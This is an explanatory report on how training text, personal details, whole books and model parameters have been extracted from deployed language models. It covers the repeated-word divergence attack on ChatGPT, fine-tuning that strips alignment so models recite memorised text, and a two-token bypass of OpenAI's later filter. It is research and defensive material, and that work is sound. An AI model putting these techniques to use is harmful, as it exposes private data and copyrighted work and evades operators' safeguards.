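# Extraction of Training Data and Model Parameters from Deployed AI Systems, and the Value of Model Weights

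## What a deployed model stores and what its users can see

A deployed AI system is a trained model that people can use, either through a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or inside another company's software. Its operator usually wants to keep three things private: the data used to train the model, the numbers it uses to compute its answers, and the records of what its users typed. All three have leaked. Researchers have extracted personal details and nearly whole books from commercial chatbots, outsiders have computed part of a closed model from its answers, and companies have left databases of conversations open to the internet. These leaks happened in different ways, depending mostly on where the information was stored and how much of the system the outsider could reach.

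### From prompt to answer

When a user types "Write to my landlord about the leak at 14 Mill Lane," the service first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, estimates that English text has about four tokens for every three words. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand tokens or more. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers (a vector) from a lookup table.

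The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. Each layer mixes the vectors of different tokens and multiplies them by large grids of numbers, so that the vector for "leak" comes to reflect a leak of water rather than of documents. The numbers in the grids and in the lookup table are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, and they don't change when the model answers a prompt. The final layer's output at the last token is the hidden state, a vector $h$ of perhaps several thousand numbers that the model uses to choose the next token.

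One more grid of weights, $W$, turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z$, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities:

$$z = Wh, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities at $T=1$ would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The service draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the letter is finished. Many recent models first write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that providers often hide.

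Very little of what a deployed model stores and computes leaves the operator's computers. A chat user sees the finished text. A programmer gets the same text through the API, the interface that lets programs query the model. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.

Operators also keep logs of prompts and answers to bill customers, trace faults and catch abuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists such logging among the defences against malicious prompts, because it lets the operator notice an attack and respond. Some providers also train later models on what their customers type, as SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* points out. The address in Mill Lane may therefore end up in the weights of a future model, even though the model that wrote the letter learned nothing from it.

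### Where the information sits

A deployed model's weights store what it retains from training, and the same weights serve every user. Extracting training text from a chatbot and reconstructing the model both recover information from those weights.

The context is the text a model processes when it generates a response. It includes the user's prompt, the earlier conversation, any documents the software has fetched, and usually a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from whoever built the application. A model can repeat its context, sometimes simply because a user asks it to. NIST cites an experiment in which a few fixed requests, such as one to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for certain models and datasets. A prompt can leak this way even if it was never in the training data.

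Like other company records, logs and internal files can leak through a stolen password or a database with no password, and taking them requires no knowledge of machine learning. The weights are also a file on the company's machines, so an intruder who copies that file gets everything stored in it.

### Why training leaves text in the weights

During training, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Over a large body of text, most of the reduction in loss comes from learning general patterns, such as grammar and common facts. No general pattern predicts the digits of a stranger's phone number, so the loss on those digits can fall only if the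 weights encode them. The training procedure does not distinguish between these two ways of reducing the loss.

NIST cites a result by Feldman that a learner must memorize some training labels to bring its error on new cases close to the lowest achievable. Memorization is therefore not simply a fault that better engineering would remove.

GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, according to *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them by storing them. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount stored rose and then stopped rising. One model with 6.86 million parameters held roughly 25 million bits. Doubling the numerical precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

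The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for networks that had to memorize random labels. In both experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Real training sets are far too big for such a store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one five-hundredth of a bit per training token. The model therefore cannot have stored most of its training text. (This extrapolates far beyond the small models that were measured, but even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion.) Memorization is very uneven, though, and a famous passage that appears on thousands of web pages has thousands of chances to be memorized. In experiments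 on real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorized individual samples until they neared capacity and then relied more on general patterns, with sample-level memorization falling as the dataset grew.

### Memorization, extraction and inference

*Memorization* is the encoding of specific training data in a model's weights. A model has memorized the first page of a novel if, given the opening line, it assigns very high probability to each word that follows.

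*Training-data extraction* means getting the model to output such text word for word, or nearly so. For example, a user types the first half of a paragraph from the novel, and the model supplies the second half. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and counts a success only if the model's next 50 tokens match the rest of the passage exactly.

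The test can mislead in both directions. A model may fail it only because the prompt was poor or a filter blocked the answer. Morris and colleagues argue that success is not conclusive either, because a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any string, and because some strings follow from general ability, as when a model correctly completes a sum it has never seen. They prefer to ask whether access to the model lets one compress a text further than general knowledge of the language would allow. Their objection has force for short or predictable strings, but much less for fifty consecutive tokens of distinctive prose prompted only by the fifty before them. For long passages, the two approaches should seldom disagree.

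*Membership inference* is deciding whether a given record was in the training data. If a model was trained on the files of patients with a rare disease, an insurer might test whether a particular person's file was among them, which would reveal the diagnosis even if the file itself could not be extracted. Training lowers a model's loss on the records it uses, so one common method is to compute the loss on the record in question and guess that it was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. Each record has less effect on the model as the training set grows. Morris and colleagues extrapolated from their experiments that most modern language models are trained on too much data for reliable membership inference on the average record. Membership may still be detectable for a record that is unusual or occurs many times.

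*Model extraction* targets the model instead of its data. An attacker might send a few thousand well-chosen queries and solve for the numbers in one layer, or collect answers in bulk and train an imitation on them, which is called distillation. NIST, citing Jagielski and colleagues, notes that a whole network cannot be recovered exactly from its answers. Reordering the units inside a layer and rearranging the next layer to match produces a different file that gives identical answers to every question, so an attacker cannot tell from the answers which file is in use. Attackers therefore settle for a model that behaves the same way, or for part of the original. Even a perfect behavioural match is computationally infeasible in general, but useful approximations are still possible.

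### What an attacker may have

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about how it works inside, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. A more concrete description of access is useful for the leaks covered here.

Anyone with an account can send prompts and read answers. Ahmed and colleagues had only this access when they tested four commercial models through their APIs, and they could not see logits or probabilities. Training-data extraction requires only this level of access.

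An API that also returns probabilities reveals much more. An attacker can use them to estimate the model's loss on a chosen text, a quantity that membership inference relies on. The probabilities also reveal partial information about the logits, from which an attacker can infer details of the model itself. Some APIs accept a logit bias as well, which raises or lowers the score of a particular token. NIST suggests restricting these features to make attacks harder, but acknowledges that this makes the API less useful to honest users.

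Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Some operators sell it as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the operator trains an adjusted copy of the model and keeps it. The customer never sees the weights but can change them, sometimes enough to undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. NIST cites an attack that used a fine-tuning interface to extract personal information from the original training data.

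Somebody who holds a model's weights can compute every hidden state and logit for any text, and choose how its tokens are sampled. No operator filters the output or logs the queries. What they learn can also help them attack models whose weights they do not hold, since hostile prompts developed on one model often work on another.

The last kind of access is to the company's own systems, through hacking, bribery or theft. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, reports 38 distinct routes to the weights and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. An intruder may also reach the logs and the training data. Companies have occasionally left their logs where anyone could read them without breaking in.

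### Open-weight and closed models

Some developers publish their models' weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for use, inspection and fine-tuning, without the full training code or dataset. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls or trusts, and outsiders can use it only as a service. One company may offer both kinds. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it kept the architecture, data and methods behind its most advanced models to itself.

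Open-weight models can be both new and highly capable. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading US models when it appeared in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In the debate that followed, Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

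RAND observes that once a model is public, guarding any particular copy is pointless. But any training data the model memorized is still at risk. Anyone can search the weights for it with white-box access, for as long as they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### One file, two kinds of contents

A closed-model company's weights are the product of nearly everything it has spent. OpenAI, in a post that The Decoder quotes, wrote that weight files "embody the power and potential of the algorithms, training data, and computing resources" behind them. In 2024 RAND, which calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation, cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing a thousand tokens with a finished model cost less than half a cent. Those prices are out of date, but the gap between the cost of training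 a model and the cost of running it explains why weights are attractive to steal. A thief avoids the cost of training and needs only the computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, some of which the weight file may reveal.

Weights are also unusually easy to steal for something so valuable. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights, which can sit in a single digital artifact, with a company's research know-how, which is scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The file may run to terabytes, which makes copying it slower and easier to notice, but the company cannot keep the weights offline, because a model has to be online to earn money. According to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing describes weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage.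 Trade-secret law gives companies one way to pursue those who take them.

The training that gives a model its valuable abilities also leaves fragments of novels, news articles and private contact details in its weights. These fragments are not stored separately. The same weights that help a model write a letter may also help it reproduce a stranger's email address, so a company cannot delete a person's data as it would delete a row from a database. The thorough remedy, in NIST's account, is to retrain the model without the record, either from the beginning or from a saved earlier stage; cheaper methods adjust the existing weights and offer weaker guarantees. Legal scholars have argued that memorized text in a weight file can itself count as a copy of the work, which would mean that a company's most valuable property may also contain copies of works that belong to others.

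## Recovering training text and personal details from ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of passages of training text word for word from GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Many researchers had assumed that large language models reveal almost none of their training text. They associated memorization with overfitting, where a model predicts its training text much better than new text, and large models hardly overfitted. GPT-2's loss on training text was only about 10% lower than on new text, but that figure is an average, and the model can still predict a few training passages far better than the rest.

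### Searching GPT-2

GPT-2 was a convenient target because anyone could download it. Its training text came from public web pages, so the experiment could expose little that was secret. OpenAI had never published the collected text, though, so the researchers could not consult it during the experiment.

The researchers first had the model write 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each. A third of the passages had no prompt. For another third, they set a high temperature and lowered it over the first 20 tokens, so that the passages had unusual openings but then became more predictable. The rest continued snippets of five to ten tokens from the web.

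To find memorized text in this pile, they started from perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts a passage:

$$\mathcal{P} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model assigned every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 50 means it predicted the tokens about as well as someone guessing among 50 equally likely tokens each time.

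Low perplexity alone is a poor guide to memorization, because the model also gives high probability to dull text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or one repeated phrase. The researchers therefore compared perplexity with a second measure, such as how much an ordinary file compressor (zlib) could shrink the passage. Zlib can shrink a repeated phrase but not a long random identifier, so if GPT-2 gives the identifier high probability, the weights probably store it.

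Ranking three sets of passages in six ways gave the researchers 18 lists, and they took 100 candidates from near the top of each. They searched the web for every candidate, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the training data. Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 were memorized training text. The best list, which ranked continuations of web snippets using the compressor, contained 67 memorized passages. The list that ranked unprompted text by perplexity alone contained 9. The 604 passages are only 0.1% of those GPT-2 generated, but nobody checked the other 598,200, so the true share may be higher.

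Forty-six of the passages named individuals outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private people. One included a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another contained six people's usernames from a chat log that appeared in a single training document.

All of this information was, or had been, on the web. Carlini and colleagues argue that reproducing it can still violate privacy, because a person who posts a phone number as the contact for a software project has not agreed to have it appear in an unrelated conversation. GPT-2 also combined memorized fragments in damaging ways. In one passage, it described a real 2013 murder but attributed it to a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting.

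### Why ChatGPT appeared safe

The same approach seemed to fail on ChatGPT. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave short random snippets to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model they tested as ChatGPT, and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens were part of a 50-token sequence that also appeared in a large collection of web text. The figure was about 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to converse.

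Part of the difference comes from the chat format. The service wraps each message in a template, so the model always starts a new reply instead of continuing the user's text. The chat model had also gone through alignment, a later stage of training that teaches it to refuse some requests and to give answers people rate highly, which seldom include recited web pages.

Neither step removes the web page from the weights. To show this, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they extracted from the chat model, removed the last 50 tokens of each, and had the model continue from there. The chat model supplied the missing tokens in 3.5% of cases, while the instruct model, given the same openings, supplied them in 75%. A developer who ran only this usual test on the chat model would have concluded that it had memorized very little, even though it had produced all of those passages.

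### Two ways around alignment

The researchers first extracted the passages by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It repeated the word several hundred times and then drifted into unrelated text, which was mostly nonsense but included some passages copied from its training data. They call this a divergence attack. It worked only with words that form a single token, and some of those worked more than a hundred times better than others.

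The researchers could only speculate about why. During training, a special marker separates one document from the next, and the model learns to ignore the text before it. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, repeating one token many times gradually produced internal vectors like those of the marker that begins a text, so repetition may also make a model ignore earlier text. But LLaMA did not output training data when it diverged, so this can be only part of the explanation.

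*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, reports extracting 27,171 distinct memorized passages with $200 worth of queries, the longest over 4,000 characters. Its introduction keeps the earlier figure of "more than 10,000". The attack was much less effective against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which diverged in 44% of attempts but produced text from only 23 training documents, at a cost of $113.

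The 2025 version adds a second attack, which uses OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The researchers uploaded 1,000 examples that taught the model to continue a text instead of replying to it. This cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. They gave each fine-tuned model 1,000 random snippets from Wikipedia and counted the answers that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of web text, excluding anything in the uploaded examples.

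| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on passages already extracted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2 Chat (70B) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

Meta also released the Llama model in the table without alignment, and that version scored 9.64%. Even with the better fine-tuning set, the aligned model scored well under half of that, so the GPT figures may also underestimate how much text could be extracted without alignment.

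Fine-tuning also lets an attacker try to extract a particular document. Given the opening of a book excerpt, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in about 4% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the books were in the training data.

### Proving a match and counting personal details

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training set, so the researchers built a substitute by merging four large public collections of training text into a 9-terabyte corpus. They indexed the corpus so that a program could quickly check whether a given string appeared in it. They counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched text in the corpus. Two writers do not independently produce the same 50 tokens of distinctive prose, so a match strongly suggests that the model was trained on some copy of the text.

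The method misses many memorized outputs. When the researchers checked 494 outputs by hand with a search engine, they found 150 that were memorized, while comparison with the corpus had identified only 70. The method also cannot detect licensed or private text that never appeared on the web, which is the kind of leak an operator would worry about most.

For the 2023 version, the researchers labelled 15,000 outputs and looked up each suspected personal detail in the corpus. They found memorized personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% contained real information. Nasr and colleagues later searched automatically for only phone numbers and email addresses, and found them in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs (9.5%). The fine-tuning attack produced only a handful.

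These percentages describe what ChatGPT wrote after someone had disrupted its normal behavior. They don't measure how often an ordinary answer contains a stranger's phone number. It is also unclear how many people were affected. The researchers mention dozens of individuals, but 16.9% of 15,000 outputs is more than 2,500. They also searched for web addresses and social-media handles, which may explain some of the difference.

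### OpenAI's response

On August 30, 2023, the researchers told OpenAI about the repeated-word attack, then waited 90 days before publishing. Around the time the paper came out, the company began rejecting prompts that repeated a single token many times. 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* that ChatGPT had also begun flagging requests to repeat a word forever as violations. Neowin noted in *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms* that the written terms did not mention repetition and banned only automated extraction. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, responding to a New York Times lawsuit in January 2024, called regurgitation a "rare bug" that it was working to eliminate.

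The filter missed prompts that repeated two-token phrases. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) describe how their security team at Dropbox used such prompts to make GPT-3.5 output more than 100 tokens of a software manual and GPT-4 output a passage from Genesis. Dropbox reported this on January 24, 2024, and OpenAI was blocking these prompts by January 29.

Both fixes screen prompts and leave the memorized text in the weights. Nasr and colleagues think extraction through fine-tuning will be harder to prevent without significant changes to the fine-tuning service. *Retracing the Past* (2025) later also proposed fine-tuning aligned models, using mismatched questions and answers, before trying to extract memorized text.

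GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 are several generations old, so the percentages reported for them are out of date. But extraction from commercial models has continued, and in 2026 researchers recovered nearly whole books from newer ones.

### What makes a record easy to extract

Language models are much more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data. Carlini and colleagues tested this using one web page from GPT-2's training set that listed the same Reddit links repeatedly, some of them hundreds of times. The full-sized GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times. The medium model reproduced about half of the links, and the smallest reproduced none. However, no fixed number of repetitions determines whether text is memorized. The full-sized model missed links that occurred 17 times but had memorized an 87-character random string that occurred only 10 times.

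*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that memorization grows log-linearly with model size, the number of duplicates in the training data and prompt length, so each tenfold increase in one of these adds roughly the same amount to the share of text that one can extract. When the researchers repeated the work on other model families, they found a similar effect of size, but the effect of duplicates was less consistent. Training for several passes over the same data also increases memorization, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did this with ChatGPT.

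*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) found that memorization fell from one release of Google's open-weight Gemma models to the next. The team attributes this to changes in architecture and training recipe.

The prompt can greatly affect how much memorized text a model reproduces. Given the first few digits of pi, GPT-2 continued correctly for 25 digits. When the prompt also said that the number was pi, GPT-2 continued correctly for 799 digits.

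*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) measured how much more training text can be extracted by trying several prompts on several versions of a model, as a real attacker could. Earlier studies had usually tested one model with one kind of prompt. The researchers tested Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, and counted a passage as extracted if any combination of prompt length, model size and training checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) produced it. Varying only the checkpoint raised the extraction rate by half. Combining any two of the three kinds of variation gave two to three times the rate of the basic test.

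When researchers gave the best single model the text that came just before a personal detail, it supplied the correct detail in 22% of cases. Pooling results across model sizes raised this to 31%, and pooling them across checkpoints to 33%.

Such a count can only rise with more attempts, which strengthens the objection by Morris and colleagues that a suitable prompt can produce almost any string. More and colleagues reply that even optimized prompts cannot extract text a model has not stored. Their reply is convincing for a 50-token passage but less so for the personal details, because the test accepted a correct answer anywhere in the next 100 tokens, where a common name might appear by chance. The tests also assume that the attacker already has the preceding text, which an auditor is more likely to have than a thief.

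### Membership inference

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that the simplest membership test, which looks only for a low loss, produces many false positives because some text is easy for any model to predict. A nursery rhyme, for example, will have a low loss whether or not a particular copy of it was in the training set.

Stronger tests correct for difficulty with reference models. The attacker trains many models similar to the target, some with the record and some without, and notes the score $s$ (usually the loss) that each one gives it. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, then asks which group the target's own score resembles:

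$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{record in training set})}{p(s \mid \text{record not in training set})}$$

Suppose the loss on a patient's file is around 2.1 in models trained with it and 2.6 in models trained without it. A target model with a loss of 2.1 was probably trained on the file. For the nursery rhyme, the loss is nearly the same in both groups, so the ratio is close to 1 and the test can't show whether the target model was trained on the rhyme.

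Training even one large language model is expensive, so early studies mostly did without reference models, and their tests often did little better than guessing. Some reported much better results, with an AUC of about 0.8. (AUC is the probability that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) But many of these studies used text from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members, so a test could score well just by detecting recent topics or vocabulary.

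In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to 1 billion parameters, drawing members and non-members at random from the same web text. With 128 reference models and a normal training schedule of one pass over the data, LiRA did better than guessing, but its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. For the billion-parameter model, the AUC was only 0.553.

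Repetition also made records easier to detect, with ten passes over the data raising the AUC for one model from 0.573 to 0.797. Records from late in training were easier to detect than early ones, and long records were often easier than short ones. Many verdicts on individual records flipped when the researchers changed only the random seed that set the order of the data.

Membership inference was less closely linked to extraction than most people had assumed. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA marked most confidently as members, 713 were in the training data. The researchers could not extract any of them in practice. Even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Training on a record can slightly change how a model responds to it and still leave the model very unlikely to reproduce it.

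This also helps explain why ranking worked so well on GPT-2. The candidates were passages GPT-2 had just generated, so it was already fairly likely to produce them, and the ranking only had to separate memorized passages from trivial ones.

These results fit the extrapolation by Morris and colleagues that membership is undetectable for the average record in a modern training set. Almost no attacker can train reference models on the scale of a commercial chatbot, and LiRA with such models is close to the best case for an attacker. It is easier to detect whether a whole collection was used in training, because weak evidence adds up over many records. More and colleagues found that varying the prompt length gave stronger statistical evidence of a dataset's use in training, from fewer samples.

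They also improved a test for books that needs no training data. It asks a model to pick the original passage from a set that also includes three paraphrases, on the theory that the model is more likely to pick text it was trained on. Combining passages of different lengths raised the test's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms) from 0.67 to 0.78 on Llama 2 70B. But the books outside the training data were again newer than those in it, so some of that accuracy may come from the difference in dates.

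### Deduplication and output filters

Deleting duplicates before training is worth doing because repetition drives memorization, but a lot of text can still be extracted afterward. OpenAI removed only whole duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, so the page of repeated Reddit links remained. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication only slightly reduced the total amount they could extract from Pythia, which they attribute to its coarseness. More and colleagues also measured a reduction, but an attacker who combined prompts and checkpoints still extracted far more from the deduplicated models than a single attack did.

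An operator can filter a model's output by comparing each answer with an index of protected text and blocking long matches. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not protect a model that people can download. A filter that looks for exact copies will also miss near copies. In tests on passages of 500 tokens, More and colleagues found twice as many extractions when they accepted 95% similarity as when they required a perfect match. A looser filter would catch more near copies but would also block more legitimate quotations and standard phrases.

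### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of models that training might produce,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing one record barely changes the outcome. The term $\delta$ allows for a tiny probability that the bound fails.

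Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, is the main example of a language model trained with differential privacy from the start. At each training step, the program computes how each example would change the weights, cuts any large change down to a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total, so no single example can have much effect. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

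Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, any outcome that had a 1% chance without a given sequence in the training data has at most a 7.4% chance with it. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the sequence was in the training data can become at most about 88% sure by studying the weights, whatever method they use.

The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, so it is weaker for a phone number that appears in several. By the usual rule for groups of records, $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of sequences containing the phone number. Google's data mix could include a document up to seven times. Seven copies give an $\varepsilon$ of 14 and a factor of about 1.2 million, which is practically no guarantee. Most sources contributed fewer than three copies, but two are enough to raise the factor to about 55.

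The differential privacy guarantee is a worst-case bound, and the model did much better in practice. The VaultGemma Team ran the usual 50-token test on about a million training samples and detected no memorization, even when counting near matches. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy showed some memorization.

Private training makes models much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 52% on a set of easy science questions, while Gemma 3 1B scored 40% and 71%. The models differ in other ways too, so the noise added during training may not explain the whole gap. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

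Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less compute, but it doesn't protect whatever the model memorized before fine-tuning. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested how this approach affects accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended. They then had the model write articles on the same subjects and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported.

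The share on AI topics was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at $\varepsilon = 8$ it seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics. The losses on science articles were smaller, about 2.5 points. These differences are modest, and the one at $\varepsilon = 16$ on AI topics was not statistically significant. But the privacy settings were very loose ($e^8$ is about 3,000), and VaultGemma, which used a much stricter setting, also made more factual errors than ordinary Gemma models.

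Ramesh and colleagues trace the errors partly to the noise, which flattens the model's probabilities and makes wrong tokens more likely. A privately trained model tended to write false facts in place of rare ones, which the researchers had expected it to leave out. Such a model learned a fact only if it occurred several times in the training data, and under stricter settings even the highest number of repetitions they tried was not enough.

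## Recovering whole books from commercial models

The longest passage Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT was a little over 4,000 characters, about two pages of a novel. Researchers have since recovered entire novels, first from an open-weight model and then from a commercial one. Open-weight models are easier to study because anyone with the weights can calculate exactly how likely the model is to reproduce a given passage.

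*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked half at random and the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

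They ran the usual test, with 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target, starting every ten characters through the whole of each book. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 of these overlapping passages. Earlier studies had mostly sampled passages at random from a whole training set, which gives an average but no result for any particular book.

### Extraction as a probability

Because a chatbot's choice of tokens is partly random, the same prompt can produce a memorized passage on one attempt and something else on the next. Following earlier work by Hayes and others, Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability $p$ that a single attempt reproduces the target exactly. This is the product of the probabilities of the target's 50 tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

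$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_{50}$ are the prompt tokens and $z_{51}$ to $z_{100}$ are the target tokens. The product of 50 numbers below 1 is usually tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, $p$ would be only about 0.5%.

If attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

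$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At $p = 1\%$, 230 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success, because the chance that they all fail is $0.99^{230}$, or about 10%. At $p = 50\%$, four attempts give a 94% chance. At $p = 0.1\%$, a 90% chance takes about 2,300 attempts. An attacker who doesn't own the book would also have to recognize the correct answer among the wrong ones.

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%, which requires a model to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%. To test whether a model could reach this threshold just by being good at English, they ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one of the novels, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, all the remaining passages had a $p$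 below one in a quadrillion.

The researchers also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only widely copied quotations in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

### Which books Llama memorized

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the most, but could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. However, it had memorized a few books almost from beginning to end, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

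Passages with a $p$ of at least 1% covered 90.89% of the Harry Potter novel, and passages with a $p$ of at least 50% covered 43.26%. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, coverage at the 1% threshold was 0.38%.

Models trained on the same collection also memorized very different amounts. At the 1% threshold, coverage of the Harry Potter novel was 25.48% for Llama 1 65B and 0.40% for Pythia 12B. Newer Llama models usually memorized more than older ones of similar size.

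Longer prompts extracted more text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage at the 0.1% threshold rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Other passages stayed below the threshold regardless of prompt length.

This procedure is useful for measuring memorization but would be a poor way to steal a book, because the attacker would need at least half of the text to write the prompts. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to generate the Harry Potter novel in one continuous run.

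They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the novel's first line, and had it write 50 tokens at a time. Each later prompt was the most recent text, up to 3,000 tokens. The program compared several possible continuations and kept the most probable one rather than drawing tokens at random, so repeating the run gives the same result. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, and the program then inserted the next chapter's heading.

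The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. Its similarity score was 0.992, where 1 means identical, and most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers had chosen this book because its passages were so easy to extract, and they say the result does not represent most of the books they tested.

### Extracting books from four commercial models

The Llama model in that experiment continues whatever text it receives, whereas commercial chatbots have been aligned and their operators may also filter the output. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether these safeguards prevent the extraction of whole books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States, and Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized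 most of the 13.

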